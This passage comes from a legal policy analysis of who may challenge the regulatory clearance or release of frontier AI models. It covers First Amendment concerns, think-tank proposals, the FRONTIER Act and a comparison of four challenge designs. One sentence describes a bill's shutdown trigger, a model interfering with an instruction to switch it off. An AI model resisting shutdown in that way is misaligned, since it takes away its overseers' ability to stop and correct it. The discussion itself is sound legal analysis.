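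Outsider review could also conflict with limits on government control of speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the First Amendment protects much of AI development and use, and warns that officials could punish a company for a model they consider "too woke". Outsider review might extend that power to anyone who can hire a lawyer. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court quickly and prove that it could ban the film. Outsider review would let a third party try to stop a release that the government had already allowed.

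Narrow grounds of challenge would remove much of this danger. A tribunal can decide whether the regulator properly tested a model's hacking ability without considering the opinions expressed in its output. If American courts treat releases as speech, any suspension would probably have to be short under *Freedman*.

### What the think tanks would allow

Most American proposals aim to protect developers from the government. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The proposal does not explicitly limit court review to developers, so a customer such as Legion might benefit. A hospital that objected to a model's clearance would not benefit, because these safeguards apply only to restrictions. LawAI, too, complains that the June order gave no due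 process to "the affected company".

Sexton would go further and require the government to vet every frontier model before release, either through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation or through licensed private auditors called *independent verification organisations* (IVOs). A developer could not release a model that failed. He thinks the centre could use classified information more easily but might be slow and open to political interference. The IVOs would be further from politics, but developers would pay them, so they might approve everything.

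His memo does not discuss appeals, but whether outsiders can appeal could depend largely on who does the vetting. A clearance from the centre would make a release lawful, so it would probably count as final agency action, which an injured outsider could challenge under the APA without a special clause. The APA does not normally cover private bodies, so outsiders probably could not use it to challenge a clearance from an IVO. A legislature that chose IVOs to keep politics out of the decision could therefore unintentionally prevent outsiders from challenging it.

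The Cato Institute opposes vetting because it expects a regulator to fall under the industry's influence or to punish companies the government dislikes. But in an earlier commentary, Cato argued that even a flawed approval system set up by Congress would have advantages over the current informal one, because officials would have to publish their reasons, and industry and scientists could criticise and appeal. This is the closest any of these think tanks comes to outsider review, although Cato does not say whether a scientist could appeal against an approval.

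Cato also claims that a company cannot turn to the courts if the government does not publish its reasons. Anthropic's lawsuits show that the claim is too strong for developers, but it is closer to true for outsiders.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined whether a system like drug approval would suit frontier models. They saw several poor fits, including the difficulty of defining the product, deep uncertainty about the harms and the number of companies that contribute to a finished system. They suggested that regulators might overcome some of these problems by learning from other AI rules and improving the tests. The difficulty of defining the product would also affect lawsuits, because a challenger has to identify which model the regulator approved. The doctors in the mifepristone case found that drug approval doesn't give outsiders an easy way into court either.

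### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, more than twice as long as the Fable shutdown. A final order could last up to 90 days and be renewed. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide and would have to show adequate evidence for the order.

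Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on some constitutional claims. After that, a federal district court in Washington would hear all cases. The Act does not say who may sue, so a customer with standing could try. But only the developer would get a hearing and see the government's evidence. If officials restricted a model on the same grounds without using the Act, only the developer would have an express right to sue.

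The bill would give almost no recourse to someone who thinks a model is too dangerous. They would have no right to request an emergency order or contest an IVO's favourable assessment. A member of the public could report a serious safety incident, but the official in charge "may" review that report and must review reports from developers. Developers would publish redacted assessments, but only federal and state officials could ask for a review of the redactions. Even the victim of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

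The bill might even leave outsiders worse off than they are now. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that the bill aims to displace. General consumer laws would still apply, but a law firm misled by a safety report could no longer easily base its claim on SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that the same two representatives released in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the draft's safety plans, fines and audits every six months, but mentions no right for outsiders to sue. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the House Science Committee had approved 11 of them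 and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model after certain incidents, such as the model interfering with an instruction to switch it off. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have to answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It would have to tell users about the order where practicable, but the bill gives users no right to appeal, and nobody could appeal a refusal to order a shutdown.

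The November elections made AI legislation more likely, but not certain. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but President Trump can still veto bills. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Crowell & Moring report that it had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November and that Lieu plans to push for his bill as well.

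*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require more reporting of safety incidents. Both changes would help outsiders get information, but neither would let them challenge a release.

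### Four ways to design a challenge

A legislature could let outsiders challenge the evaluation report, the release or both. The designs below assume that a public authority certifies the report. For outsiders to challenge the release, there must also be a public decision at that stage, such as a licence.

| Design | Speed | Secrecy | Accuracy | Fairness to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the report only | Fast: the case can finish before launch | The tribunal handles one secret file | Misses later training and the terms of release | Poor for people who learn of the danger at launch |
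| Review of the release only, with the report open to attack | Slow at the worst moment, just before launch | One larger file, close to launch | Best: the tribunal can compare the tested and released versions | Good if the tribunal can suspend the release |
| Review of both | Slowest, with two possible cases | Two rounds of secret evidence | High, but with repeated arguments | Widest rights, mostly for those who can pay for two cases |
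| Review of the report, reopened if the model changes | Fast unless something changes | The second file covers only the change | High if somebody reports the change | Good if newly endangered people can join |

In the earlier hospital example, outsiders had until 12 April to challenge the report. The developer then retrained the model in late April and released it on 20 May. If outsiders can challenge only the report, the hospital cannot challenge the retraining. Allowing challenges only to the report suits products that stay the same after testing, but AI models often change.

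If outsiders can challenge only the release, the hospital can raise all its objections in one case. But if the regulator grants the licence on the morning of 20 May and the developer publishes the model's weights that afternoon, the right is of little use, because the hospital has only hours to act before the weights are public. A compulsory two-week gap between the licence and publication would fix this, but it would delay every developer, including those whom nobody wants to challenge.

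If both the report and the release were open to review, the hospital could choose which to challenge. England's two-stage system for infrastructure is tolerable because opponents usually cannot reargue the policy when they challenge the project. Without a similar rule, a rival could lose a challenge to the report in April and bring much the same case against the release in May.

Reopening the report only if the model changes seems the best of the four options. A developer that released exactly what the regulator had tested would face one early round of litigation. In the example, the hospital could return in May, but only to argue about the retraining. The law should also count significant new information as a change. The early round would have to meet the conditions described earlier for closing a later stage.

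This design works only if challenges are decided quickly, and the bills in Congress show that legislators think this is possible when a developer is the one complaining. Suppose a tribunal used the FRONTIER Act's deadlines of ten days to apply and 30 days to decide. If the developer reported the retraining on 30 April, the hospital would have until 10 May to object and the tribunal until 9 June to rule. Suspending the release until then would delay the launch by 20 days. That is far less than 39 weeks, but slightly longer than the Fable shutdown, which Legion described as a threat to its existence.

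The tribunal should therefore suspend a release only rarely. English courts have occasionally required more than an arguable case before letting a challenge proceed. In *Mass Energy* (1994), the Court of Appeal asked whether a challenge to a waste contract was likely to succeed, partly because delay would hold up a new incinerator and partly because the judges already had the documents. The tribunal could apply the same test before suspending a release. It could be more willing to suspend the publication of weights than a launch that the developer can reverse.

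Another advantage of an American tribunal inside an agency is that Article III limits who can go to federal court but not who can take part in an agency's hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can therefore admit interveners under its own rules. Congress could let a recognised safety charity argue before the tribunal even if the charity had suffered no injury, though the charity would still need an injured member to take the case to a federal court. Special advocates could handle the secret evidence, perhaps under the terms the FRONTIER Act sets for auditors, who may have to read documents on the developer's premises without copying them.

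Outsiders also need to be told when the model has changed. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that decides its earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, because of new information or a material change to the model, must report this to the government and the developer within seven days. But the bill requires only the regular assessments to be published. Publishing a short notice of each such report would give outsiders a start date for their ten days.
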